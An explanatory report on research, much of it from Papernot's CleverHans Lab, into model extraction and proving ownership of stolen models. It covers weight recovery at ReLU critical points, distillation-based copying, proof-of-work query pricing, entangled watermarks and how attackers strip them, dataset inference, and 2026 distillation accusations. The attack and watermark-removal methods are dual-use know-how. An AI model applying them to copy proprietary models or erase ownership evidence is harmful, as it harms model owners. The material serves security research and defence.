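# CleverHans Lab research on model extraction and ownership resolution

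## How a model is copied through its query interface

Model extraction is copying a machine learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without seeing inside it. Ownership resolution is using evidence to decide whether a suspect model derives from the model or data of someone who claims it was stolen. Nicolas Papernot leads the CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. The lab works on the security and privacy of machine learning and has studied both problems. Most of its experiments on them date from 2020 to 2022 and use image classifiers, which are far smaller than today's commercial language models.

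Companies often sell access to a model without releasing the model itself. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, through a query interface, and the service returns an answer. The least detailed interfaces return only a label, such as "cat". Others add a confidence score for that label, for the few most likely labels, or for all of them. The most detailed return logits, the raw numbers that the model computes for every label before a last step converts them into probabilities. The model that an attacker copies is called the victim model, and the result is called the stolen copy.

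*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), the founding paper of this line of work, came from Google Research and Northeastern University rather than the Toronto lab, though Papernot was a co-author. It was presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2020. The paper distinguishes two motives for copying a model. A thief wants to use the model without paying for it, or for the data and computation that went into it. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a copy on which to prepare attacks against the original. With the copy's weights, the attacker can much more easily construct adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong answer) or work out whose records were in the training data.

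Owners can try to prevent copying or to prove it afterwards. Prevention is difficult because the answers that let an attacker train a copy are the same ones that customers pay for. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) granted in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* that some kinds of extraction may be impossible to stop if the attacker can make enough queries and the answers are accurate. The lab therefore went on to study both prevention, by making queries require more computation, and evidence of theft, such as watermarks and tests based on the owner's training data.

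That evidence is statistical. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the suspect is an independent model, meaning that its makers never used the claimant's model or data. The p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least as strong as what was observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose an owner holds ten secret inputs to which the victim model gives odd answers, and an independent model would give each odd answer with probability 1 in 10. If the suspect gives five of them, the p-value is about 0.0016, the probability that an independent model would match five or more by luck. This is not the probability that the suspect is independent, which also depends on how likely theft was before seeing the evidence.

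A false positive is an independent model that the test wrongly flags as stolen. An owner who accuses whenever the p-value falls below 0.01 should wrongly accuse at most about one independent model in a hundred. This limit holds only if independent models give the odd answers no more than 1 time in 10, as the owner assumed. If they give them more often, the p-values come out too small and false accusations become more common.

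### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Accuracy is how often a model gives the correct answer on the task. Fidelity is how often the stolen copy gives the same answer as the victim model, mistakes included. If the victim model labels a badly written 7 as a 1, a copy gains accuracy by answering 7 and fidelity by answering 1, so the two aims conflict wherever the victim model errs. A thief has no reason to copy the errors, but an attacker who wants the copy for reconnaissance needs it to reproduce them.

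Both quantities depend on the inputs used to measure them. A copy can have high fidelity on task data, meaning the kind of inputs the victim model was built for, yet disagree widely with the victim model on distorted images or noise. The limiting case is functional equivalence, where the two models give the same output on every possible input.

An attacker cannot go beyond that limit and identify the exact weights. A neuron in these networks multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a neuron's bias and all its incoming weights while halving all its outgoing weights does not change the network's output. Neither does reordering the neurons within a layer or adding a neuron that always outputs zero. Infinitely many sets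 of weights therefore give identical answers to every query, so an attacker cannot tell them apart by querying the model.

In the worst case, an attacker cannot efficiently make a functionally equivalent copy of a model. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with one hidden layer of 3k neurons whose output is zero except on about one in p^k inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so an attacker may have to search about 17 million possibilities to copy a network of only nine neurons (k = 3). Nobody trains such networks on purpose, but they show that any efficient attack must assume something about its target.

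### Training a copy on the victim's answers

The natural way to copy a model is to train a new one, much as the owner trained the original. The attacker collects unlabelled inputs, queries the victim model with them, and trains a new network to reproduce its outputs. Researchers call this technique distillation, and it also has many legitimate uses.

For a test at realistic scale, Jagielski and colleagues chose as victim model an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on 1 billion Instagram images. It scored 84.2% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes of image. The attacker had the 1.3 million public ImageNet training images, with their labels hidden, and paid for answers on a tenth of them. The best stolen copy reached 64.5% accuracy. The same training method with ImageNet's own labels reached 62.5%. (The method included an auxiliary exercise, guessing by how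 much an image had been rotated, which let the network learn from the other nine tenths as well.)

Training on the victim model's answers instead of the public labels improved the copy by only two points, leaving it almost twenty points behind the original. With answers on all 1.3 million images, the advantage over public labels was even smaller. For the larger of two network designs, the correct label was among the copy's five best guesses 94.26% of the time, compared with 93.70% when trained on the public labels and 97.2% for the victim model. Restricting the interface to the five highest probabilities barely hindered the attack.

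Results were much stronger on smaller images, where methods for learning from few labels had advanced further. One such method, MixMatch, trains a network partly on its own guesses about unlabelled images, together with altered versions of the images. The tests used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks). With only 250 queries, the copy made with MixMatch reached 95.82% accuracy on SVHN and 87.98% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training on the victim model's answers reached 94.25% and 86.51% with 4,000 queries. With 4,000 queries, MixMatch reached 97.07% and 93.29%, close to the victim models' 97.36% and 95.75%.

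Query limits look weak against an attack that needs 250 answers. However, the attacker in this experiment had a large advantage because the unlabelled images were the victim model's own training images. A real attacker would normally have only similar images.

High accuracy here meant high fidelity, since two models that are nearly always right must nearly always agree. To test how high fidelity could go, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of how the victim model was trained. They repeatedly trained copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and controlled two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the order of the training examples. When both matched the victim's, the copy and the victim agreed on 93.7% of test images, and the remaining disagreement came from variation in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic. When neither was matched,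 they agreed on 93.4%, a difference too small to mean much. On adversarial examples, agreement was 73.6% with both matched and 67.1% with neither.

The exact ceiling is specific to that dataset, on which the networks were about 90% accurate; on SVHN, the best MixMatch copy had a fidelity of 97.61%. The reasoning behind the ceiling applies more generally. When two runs of the same training disagree about an input, the answer depends on chance as well as on the victim model, and an attacker who trains a copy has no way to reproduce that randomness.

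### Recovering the weights of a small network

An attacker can also calculate the weights instead of learning them. Jagielski and colleagues developed such an attack for networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks because there are two sets of weights. They built on a theoretical scheme by Smitha Milli and others that needed the model's gradients, but their attack needs only its outputs.

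The attack exploits the fact that ReLU is piecewise linear. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off, where the slope changes abruptly. An input at which a neuron is exactly at its switching point is called a critical point, and the attack begins by finding one for every hidden neuron.

For example, the output along a line segment of inputs might be f(t) = 1 + 3·ReLU(t − 0.4), with t running from 0 to 1. An attacker who does not know this formula can make two queries close together at each end to find the end values, 1 and 2.8, and the end slopes, 0 and 3. The line through the left end with slope 0 stays at 1. The line through the right end with slope 3 is 2.8 − 3(1 − t), which equals 1 at t = 0.4. If the interval contains only one bend, it must be at t = 0.4, where the output is 1. A fifth query at that point confirms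 this.

The last query detects intervals with more than one bend. For example, the function 1 + ReLU(t − 0.2) + 2·ReLU(t − 0.5) has the same end values and slopes, but it bends twice. At t = 0.4 its output is 1.2 instead of the calculated value of 1, so the attacker knows to divide the interval and try again. This method gets more than 20 binary digits of precision from a handful of queries, while an ordinary binary search needs about one query for each additional digit.

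At a critical point, the attacker measures how much the slope changes across the bend in each input direction. Ignoring sign, each change equals the neuron's weight for that input times its outgoing weight. For a neuron with incoming weights 0.5 and −1.5 and an outgoing weight of 4, the changes are 2 and 6, so the second incoming weight is three times the size of the first. The absolute sizes remain unknown, but they don't affect the output, as the doubling and halving of weights showed.

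The attacker next finds the weights' relative signs by measuring along both directions at once. If the two weights had the same sign, the change would be 2 + 6 = 8. It is 4, so the signs are opposite. This determines every weight relative to the others, but not which side of the bend each neuron is active on. To determine that, the attacker finds an input at which all the hidden neurons receive zero, then steps forwards and backwards from it in a direction that affects only one neuron. The output changes only on the side where that neuron is active.

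Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute the hidden values. The output is a weighted sum of these values, so the attacker can find the remaining weights from queries already made, using least squares, the standard method for fitting such sums.

The attack took about 150,000 queries on a network with 12,500 parameters and about 1.2 million on one with 100,000. Both networks were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

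| Parameters | Queries | Fidelity, direct recovery | Fidelity, hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 2^17.2 | 100% | – |
| 25,000 | 2^18.2 | 100% | – |
| 50,000 | 2^19.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 2^20.2 | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 2^21.2 | – | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 2^22.2 | – | 99.31% |

A fidelity of 99.98% means disagreement on two of the 10,000 test images. Fidelity was lost because about one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong. Each wrong estimate gave a wrong weight and then a wrong bias, which disturbed every calculation that involved the neuron. The hybrid method repairs this with a small amount of training that keeps the recovered first-layer weights fixed and learns only a correction to the biases and the weights of the second layer. Adversarial examples made on the hybrid attack's copies fooled the victim models every time.

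This attack is far more successful than the learning-based ones, which reached at most about 93%, but its conditions are much stricter. The attacker must receive logits at 64-bit precision and be free to submit arbitrary inputs. The network must have a single hidden layer with fewer neurons than input features. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledged that returning only labels, or slightly perturbed probabilities, would defeat the attack. In deeper networks, the attacker could not tell which layer a critical point belonged to, had only indirect control over the inputs to later layers, and would carry small errors from each layer into the next.

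### Where both lines stand in 2026

Cryptographers took up direct recovery, and progress was slower than the early papers suggested. A follow-up by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov in 2020 recovered networks with three hidden layers, but only very small ones trained on random data. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, combined the published methods in one program and tested them on standard data. They recovered a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. They also found that researchers had been focusing on the wrong step, because finding the signs was by then quick and finding the weight ratios took nearly all the time.

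In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) extended extraction to deeper networks, recovering some with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. Extracting one trained on MNIST took roughly 300 million queries and less than two hours, and the copy's output was within 0.003% of the original's on about three quarters of the input space. The attack failed at the seventh layer when each layer had sixteen neurons, and it still relied on 64-bit raw outputs.

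Extraction attacks no longer need raw outputs either, but working without them takes many queries. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only class labels, a restriction that would have stopped the 2020 attack. They copied trained networks with four and six hidden layers of sixteen neurons, with over 98% agreement on random inputs. The networks had fewer than 15,000 parameters, yet copying them took between 5 billion and 106 billion queries, which any commercial service would notice. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) overcame a training method that its designers had presented only a year earlier as protection against weight recovery.

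Copying by training has become a foreign policy issue. Officials speak of "distillation attacks", which is another name for model extraction, as Uren (2026) notes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese firms of distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the White House made a similar accusation in April.

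The most detailed version is a joint advisory published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens (fragments of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Some of the traffic allegedly ran through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the evasion of safeguards and the breach of the model developers' terms of use.

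Some details of the advisory conflict. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of its sources includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025. This calls for more caution about the particulars than about the general charge. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Researchers have long proposed altering answers, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying still gets a worse product.

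Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. The foreign ministry called on Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique used everywhere, including at American companies, and that the US was applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

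The two governments therefore agree that distillation is ordinary practice but disagree about whether these companies did anything wrong. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train domestic rivals, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Such documents can show that copying is common, but to show that a particular model was copied from theirs, an owner needs evidence from the model itself.

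## Two defences installed before a theft: costlier queries and entangled watermarks

The lab developed two defences that have to be in place before anyone queries the model. Calibrated proof of work makes customers spend computing time on every answer, and more when their queries look like an attempt to copy the model. Entangled watermarks change how the owner trains the victim model, so a stolen copy inherits odd responses that the owner can recognise.

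### From query to answer

Earlier defences altered or shortened the answers, or tried to detect attackers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) left the answers intact but required customers to do some computation before receiving them. When a customer sends a batch of images, the service estimates how much the answers would reveal and adds this to the customer's running total. It then sends back a puzzle whose difficulty depends on the total. Once the customer's computer solves the puzzle, the service checks the solution, runs the victim model and releases the labels.

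The puzzle comes from HashCash, which Adam Back designed to deter floods of unwanted requests and which Bitcoin later used for mining. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without calculating it. The service sends a text, and the customer must find an ending that makes the hash of the whole text begin with k zeros. Each try succeeds with probability 1 in 2^k, so the puzzle takes 2^k tries on average, or about a million for 20 zeros. The service can check a solution by calculating one hash.

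HashCash originally counted zeros in hexadecimal notation, where each additional zero multiplies the work by 16. Five zeros took less than a second, six could take 20 seconds, and seven could take up to 511 seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues counted binary zeros instead, so each additional zero only doubles the work.

The service uses PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) to estimate how much an answer reveals about the training data. PATE comes from differential privacy, which measures how much a system's output discloses about individual training records. The owner splits the training data into parts, trains a "teacher" model on each, and has the teachers vote on the label for every query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer hardly depends on any one part of the data, so it reveals little. If they disagree, the answer depends on particulars of the data and reveals more.

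PATE adds random noise to the vote counts, and the privacy cost depends on how likely the noise is to change the winner. That probability is at most

½ · Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ),

where n* is the number of votes for the winning label, nᵢ the number for each other label, and σ the amount of noise. The function erfc falls rapidly towards zero as the gap between the two counts grows. With the CIFAR-10 settings of 50 teachers and σ = 2, a vote of 26 to 24 gives 0.24, while a vote of 45 to 5 gives practically zero. The service uses the votes only to set the price. The customer still receives the victim model's own answer, without noise.

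The puzzle's difficulty also depends on how a customer compares with normal users. The owner uses records of legitimate customers to predict the total privacy cost that a normal user would have reached after the same number of queries as the customer. The absolute difference x between the customer's actual total and this prediction sets the solving time, through the formula a^x. Dziedzic and colleagues chose a = 1.0075, so each further unit of difference adds 0.75% to the time, compounded. A second formula, fitted to measured solving times, converts the time into the number of zeros the puzzle requires. Because x is an absolute difference, an unusually low total also increases the solving time.

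### What the puzzles cost attackers

The CIFAR-10 results show which users the defence slows down. The times are totals for all queries, and the last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

| User | Images sent | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal user | Task data | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7% |
| MixMatch attacker | Task data | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7% |
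| Jacobian attacker | A few task images and altered versions of them | 9,000 | 148 | 200 | 30.5% |
| Knockoff attacker | CIFAR-100 images | 9,000 | 148 | 23,921 | 64.0% |
| Knockoff attacker | CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
| DataFree attacker | Synthetic images | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2% |

The Knockoff attacker, who had only pictures of other kinds of object, needed about 160 times as long as before to get 9,000 answers. The total privacy cost of the attacker's queries was only 18% above a normal user's, but the exponential formula turned that difference into hours of work.

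The defence delayed the MixMatch attacker by 31 seconds, and that attacker made the best copy. The defence adds more time to unusual queries, so it does little to slow an attacker who has task data. Unlike in the 2020 experiments, the attacker's images came from the test set, which was not used to train the victim model.

Even the harder puzzles require only modest computation in absolute terms. With 30,000 queries, the Knockoff attacker needed about 24 hours of computation to obtain a copy with 87.8% accuracy. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also distribute the puzzles across several machines.

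The defence may slow normal users more than the table suggests, because the table's times without puzzles appear to include calculating the privacy cost. Labelling 64 CIFAR-10 images took 0.25 seconds without that calculation and 1.03 seconds with it. For 9,000 images, this comes to about 35 and 145 seconds, and the second figure is close to the 148 seconds the table gives for queries without puzzles. If that time does include the calculation, the whole defence made a normal user's queries take about five times as long, rather than 1.2 times.

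The experiments also simulated normal users by drawing task data at random. An honest customer with unusual images, such as scans from a new type of machine, would look like an attacker. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest allowing a range of normal costs when legitimate customers differ widely.

They also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One sent only images on which the stolen copy was already confident, which lowered the privacy cost but in most cases also lowered the copy's accuracy. Another knew the exact privacy cost of every query in advance and chose the queries with the lowest. This gained little with task data, because the privacy costs hardly differed. With CIFAR-100 images and a variant of the privacy cost measure, it cut the computation from 290,377 to 139,208 seconds, but accuracy fell from 87.8% to 70.5%. A third attacker mixed task data with other images and did worse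 than someone who sent task data alone.

An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that each account must still solve its own puzzles. However, the difficulty grows exponentially with an account's accumulated excess, so many accounts with a small excess each would need far less computation in total than one account with a large excess. They also reply that the service could set the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, whoever sends it, which would meet this objection. They left building and testing that version to future work.

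### Why ordinary watermarks disappear

A watermark helps a model's owner identify copies but does not make copying harder. The owner usually adds a mark, such as a small white square, to some training images and trains the model to give them a chosen wrong label. A suspect model that gives marked images the same wrong label is probably a copy. This works well if a thief takes the model file, but Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, showed that it often fails when the thief trains a new model on the victim model's answers.

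Their example is a model that takes two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, it should also answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1, a value that never occurs in task data. A small network achieves both by calculating the score

ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answering 1 if the score is positive. On task data nothing inside the ReLUs is negative, so the score simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. When x₂ is −1, the score is simply x₁, which is positive, and the watermark works.

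An attacker who sends only task data sees only the effects of x₁ + x₂ − 1. The copy in the example learned nearly the same rule, with the score 0.96·ReLU(x₁) + 1.08·ReLU(x₂) − 1. When x₂ is −1, this score is at most −0.04, so the copy answers 0. The attacker has therefore avoided copying the watermark without needing to know that it existed.

In larger networks, ordinary and marked images tend to activate different neurons. Jia and colleagues saw this in a network with 32 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits, where the marked images also activated fewer neurons. A copy trained on ordinary images reproduces only the part of the network that handles those images.

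### Entangling the watermark with the task

Jia and colleagues address this by making the victim model process marked and ordinary images in the same way, so that a copy cannot learn one without the other. The owner picks a source class, whose images will carry the mark, and a target class, whose label the model should give those images. The mark must not make an image look like the target class. For example, a bar across the top of a handwritten 1 makes it look like a 7, so an independent model would also label it 7, producing a false positive. For networks where marked source-class images were hard to entangle with ordinary ones, the owner used images from another dataset, such as handwritten digits for a clothing classifier.

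The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how thoroughly two groups of points mix. Here the points are the numbers that a layer of the network computes for each image, and the groups are the marked images and the real images of the target class. For N points xᵢ with group labels yᵢ, the loss is

−(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ Σ(j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ) exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ(k≠i) exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ].

Each exponential is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points. The fraction is therefore the share of a point's neighbourhood that belongs to its own group. The temperature T sets how far the neighbourhood extends.

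Suppose that T is 1 and that two marked images lie at 0 and 1 on a line, while two ordinary ones lie at 10 and 11. Each point's nearest neighbour is then from its own group, so the fraction is almost 1 and the loss is almost 0. If the ordinary images instead lie at 0 and 1, where the marked ones are, the fraction falls to 0.21 and the loss rises to 1.55, so a high loss means that the groups are entangled.

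The owner wants a high value, so the training objective subtracts it:

total loss = cross-entropy − κ · (sum of the soft nearest neighbour losses over the layers).

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the weight κ sets how much entanglement counts relative to it. A larger κ makes the watermark more durable and the model less accurate.

Training alternates between the two aims. The owner trains on r ordinary batches with κ set to zero, then sets κ above zero for one batch that mixes marked images with real images of the target class, all given the target label. The owner then adjusts the temperatures and repeats the process. On Fashion-MNIST, extraction could remove the watermark if r was above 3, and accuracy dropped sharply if r was below 1. With the extra batches, the owner trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

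### How well the watermark survived in the original tests

Jia and colleagues gave the attacker the victim model's training inputs and network design. They measured watermark success on the stolen copies as the share of marked images that received the target label, minus the same share on a model without a watermark.

| Dataset | Ordinary watermark | Entangled watermark | Accuracy the victim model lost (points) |
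|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.31% | 65.68% | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.96% | 58.10% | 0.17 |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 3.55% | 41.65% | 0.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 5.68% | 24.63% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.31% | 21.55% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.83% | 18.74% | 0.41 |
| Average | 5.77% | 38.39% | 0.81 |

The advantage is clear on the simple datasets but much smaller on the harder ones. On CIFAR-10, the watermark's success rate was only 25.74% even in the victim model.

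An owner does not need a high watermark success rate to claim ownership. Jia and colleagues calculated that 30 queries are enough for a claim at 95% confidence when the rate exceeds 23%, and that the 18.74% rate on CIFAR-10 requires just under 100.

The calculation assumes that independent models give the target label no more often than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. Later measurements contradict this. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 17.53% on CIFAR-10 models without a watermark. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) had to set the threshold for a claim at 16.4% on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%, to keep false positives at one in twenty. An owner therefore has to train independent models and measure the rate.

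Jia and colleagues also tried to remove the watermark. Pruning deletes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, but lowering watermark success below 20% this way reduced the copy's accuracy by more than 40 points. Fine-pruning, which continues training after the deletions, was more effective. In the attacker's best case, it lowered watermark success to around 20% without harming the copy, but that was still enough to support an ownership claim.

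An attacker who knew the method but not the two classes could guess them and train the copy to separate them. On Fashion-MNIST, the watermark's success rate fell from 48.81% to 22.82% after a wrong guess and to 6.34% after a right one. Ten classes give 90 pairs, and Jia and colleagues argued that trying them all would defeat the purpose of stealing. The attacker could also filter out suspicious queries and refuse to answer them. The filters caught over 90% of the marked images, but they also rejected so many ordinary images that accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points.

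### What independent tests found

Lukas and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, tested eleven watermarking schemes against a wide range of attacks. They counted a watermark as removed if it fell below the threshold for claiming ownership while the copy lost at most five points of accuracy. No scheme withstood every attack. Entangled watermarks were among the better ones. They survived when the attacker trained a new copy with the victim model's network design, but on CIFAR-10 they did not survive when the copy used a different design.

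Entangled watermarks failed on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the attacker started with a network already trained on other images and then trained it on the victim model's answers. Jia and colleagues had reported that their watermark withstood transfer learning, but they had tested the reverse order, in which the attacker extracts the model first and then adapts the copy to a new task. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the watermark sits in the early layers, which a pre-trained network does not have to learn again. On ImageNet, the attack took 23 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $10.

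Removing the entangled watermark on ImageNet lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by about three points, compared with at most two for the other schemes. But the watermark can also harm the owner's model. Lukas and colleagues noticed that the victim model sometimes lost the ability to recognise one entire class. This is easy to miss because, with 1,000 classes, it lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

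Recent results vary widely on how well the watermark passes to a copy. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found it in over 99% of cases, while Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, found it in 15% when the attacker received probabilities and 0.6% when the attacker received only labels. The two teams used different extraction attacks, and their versions of the watermark behaved differently even on independent models, where Mei and colleagues measured a rate of zero. Neither study isolates the cause, so an owner has to test the watermark on trial copies rather than rely on the published success rates.

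The gap between probabilities and labels recurred on other datasets. Watermark success was 50.76% with probabilities and 3.62% with labels on CIFAR-100, and 43.76% and 10.37% respectively on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Returning probabilities does not solve the problem, because an attacker can keep only the most likely label. On CIFAR-10, training on labels alone lowered the copies' accuracy by less than four points.

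An attacker may still be able to remove a watermark that passes to the copy. *SEW* (2026) distinguishes removal by extraction, which needs only queries, from removal by modifying a model, which needs its parameters, and notes that the second kind can demand very little of the attacker. A thief always has the parameters of their own copy. Xiao and colleagues developed a removal method of this second kind, which also needs 5% of the task data. It cut the entangled watermark's success rate from 99.65% to 5.88%, below the rate they had measured on independent models, while the copy's accuracy fell only from 89.15% to 88.51%. Three older methods also reduced the watermark's success rate to about 10% or less.

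The same removal method defeated MEA-Defender, a later watermark that *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes as building on the entangled one, cutting the watermark's success from 99.20% to 4.76%. Xiao and colleagues proposed a replacement that teaches the model an extra class of unrelated images. After removal attempts, the new watermark still scored between 65% and 89% on copies across five datasets, though on a looser measure that counts two labels as a match instead of one.

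Mei and colleagues instead simulated the theft during training. The owner trains a practice copy on the victim model's answers, checks how well the watermark shows in it, and adjusts the victim model to strengthen the copy's watermark. On CIFAR-10, the watermark's success rate was 99.87% on real copies trained on the victim's probabilities and 97.56% on those trained on labels alone. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 95.42% and 68.68%. The watermark also survived pruning, reduced numerical precision and a second round of extraction, but Mei and colleagues did not test it against the removal method that had defeated the entangled watermark.

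## Dataset inference: proving theft from the owner's training data

An owner who released a model without a watermark can still look for traces of its training data in a suspect model. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) reasoned that every thief wants what the victim model learned from that data. A stolen copy should therefore behave slightly differently on the training data than on fresh data of the same kind, however it was stolen. The owner has the training data and can measure the difference. This requires no change to the victim model and doesn't reduce its accuracy.

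Dataset inference resembles membership inference, a privacy attack that tests whether one record was in a model's training data. A single record usually gives too weak a signal for a reliable answer. In dataset inference, the signals from many records are combined and used to reach one conclusion about the whole set.

### Many weak traces

Maini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear classifier. Each data point has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two groups of features. One group equals y times a fixed vector u, so it reveals the label. The other consists of D features of pure noise with variance σ². The classifier goes through m training points once and, for each one, adds y times its features to the weights. To classify a point, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and takes the sign. The sum times the correct label is the margin, which measures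 how far the point lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

Each training point's noise becomes part of the weights. When the classifier scores the same point again, the dot product of this noise with itself raises the margin by Dσ² on average. A new point's margin has no such increase. However, the noise of all the other training points shifts every margin at random. With D = 900, m = 50,000 and σ = 1, the average increase is 900, while the random shifts have a standard deviation of about 6,700.

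Membership inference has to detect the bonus in a single margin. If half the candidates are training points, it succeeds with probability

Φ(√(D/2m)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This comes to about 0.54 (the paper prints 0.526), hardly better than tossing a coin, and it approaches 0.5 as m grows.

An owner can instead average the margins of all 50,000 training points and compare the result with the average for 50,000 fresh points. The random shifts now largely cancel out, and the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of only about 42, against a bonus of 900. Dataset inference succeeds with probability

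Φ(√D / (2√2)),

which falls short of 1 by about 10^-26 and does not depend on m.

### From distances to an ownership claim

Deep networks have no such simple margin, so the owner measures how much an image must change before the model changes its label. One method, MinGD, uses the suspect model's gradients, which the owner might obtain through a court. For each other class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model choose that class. With ten classes and three definitions of distance, this gives 30 numbers per image. Another method, Blind Walk, needs only the model's labels. The owner moves the image step by step in a random direction until the label changes, records the distance, and does this for 30 directions. Testing 100 images this way takes just under 30,000 queries.

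The owner first computes these numbers on the victim model, for both its training images and public images it has not seen. The owner then trains a small network, the confidence regressor, to use the numbers to give the training images lower scores. Next, the owner computes the numbers on the suspect model and feeds them to the same regressor. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, shows whether the victim's training images score lower than the public ones by more than chance would explain. If they don't, the result is inconclusive and does not clear the suspect.

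Maini and colleagues tried six kinds of theft, revealing only ten private images each time. The table gives approximate p-values.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, MinGD | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, MinGD | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim model itself | 10^-4 | 10^-42 | 10^-16 | 10^-44 |
| Owner's data, labelled by the victim model | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-2 | 10^-5 |
| Owner's data, different network design | 10^-4 | 10^-10 | 10^-6 | 10^-14 |
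| Victim model after further training | 10^-5 | 10^-27 | 10^-7 | 10^-10 |
| Copy made with synthetic images | 10^-2 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |
| Copy made by queries, labels only | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 10^-1 |
| Copy made by queries, probabilities | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 10^-1 |
| Independent model | 1 | 0.675 | 0.545 | 1 |

The test most easily recognised a victim model that the thief had trained further, and a network of a different design trained on the owner's data. It was weaker against copies made by queries and against the copy made with synthetic images, even though that thief had the model file. On CIFAR-100, the test with Blind Walk was inconclusive for both query-based thefts, with p-values of about 0.1. The test becomes stronger when the owner reveals more images. For the copy trained on probabilities, the owner needed about 40 images with Blind Walk and 20 with MinGD.

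### False accusations and missed thefts

The independent model in the table was a poor control. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that it was trained on the same public images that the regressor had used as examples of unseen data. It would therefore have larger margins on the public images than on the private ones, the opposite of what a stolen copy shows. This made the independent model easier to distinguish from a stolen copy than an ordinary competitor's model would be.

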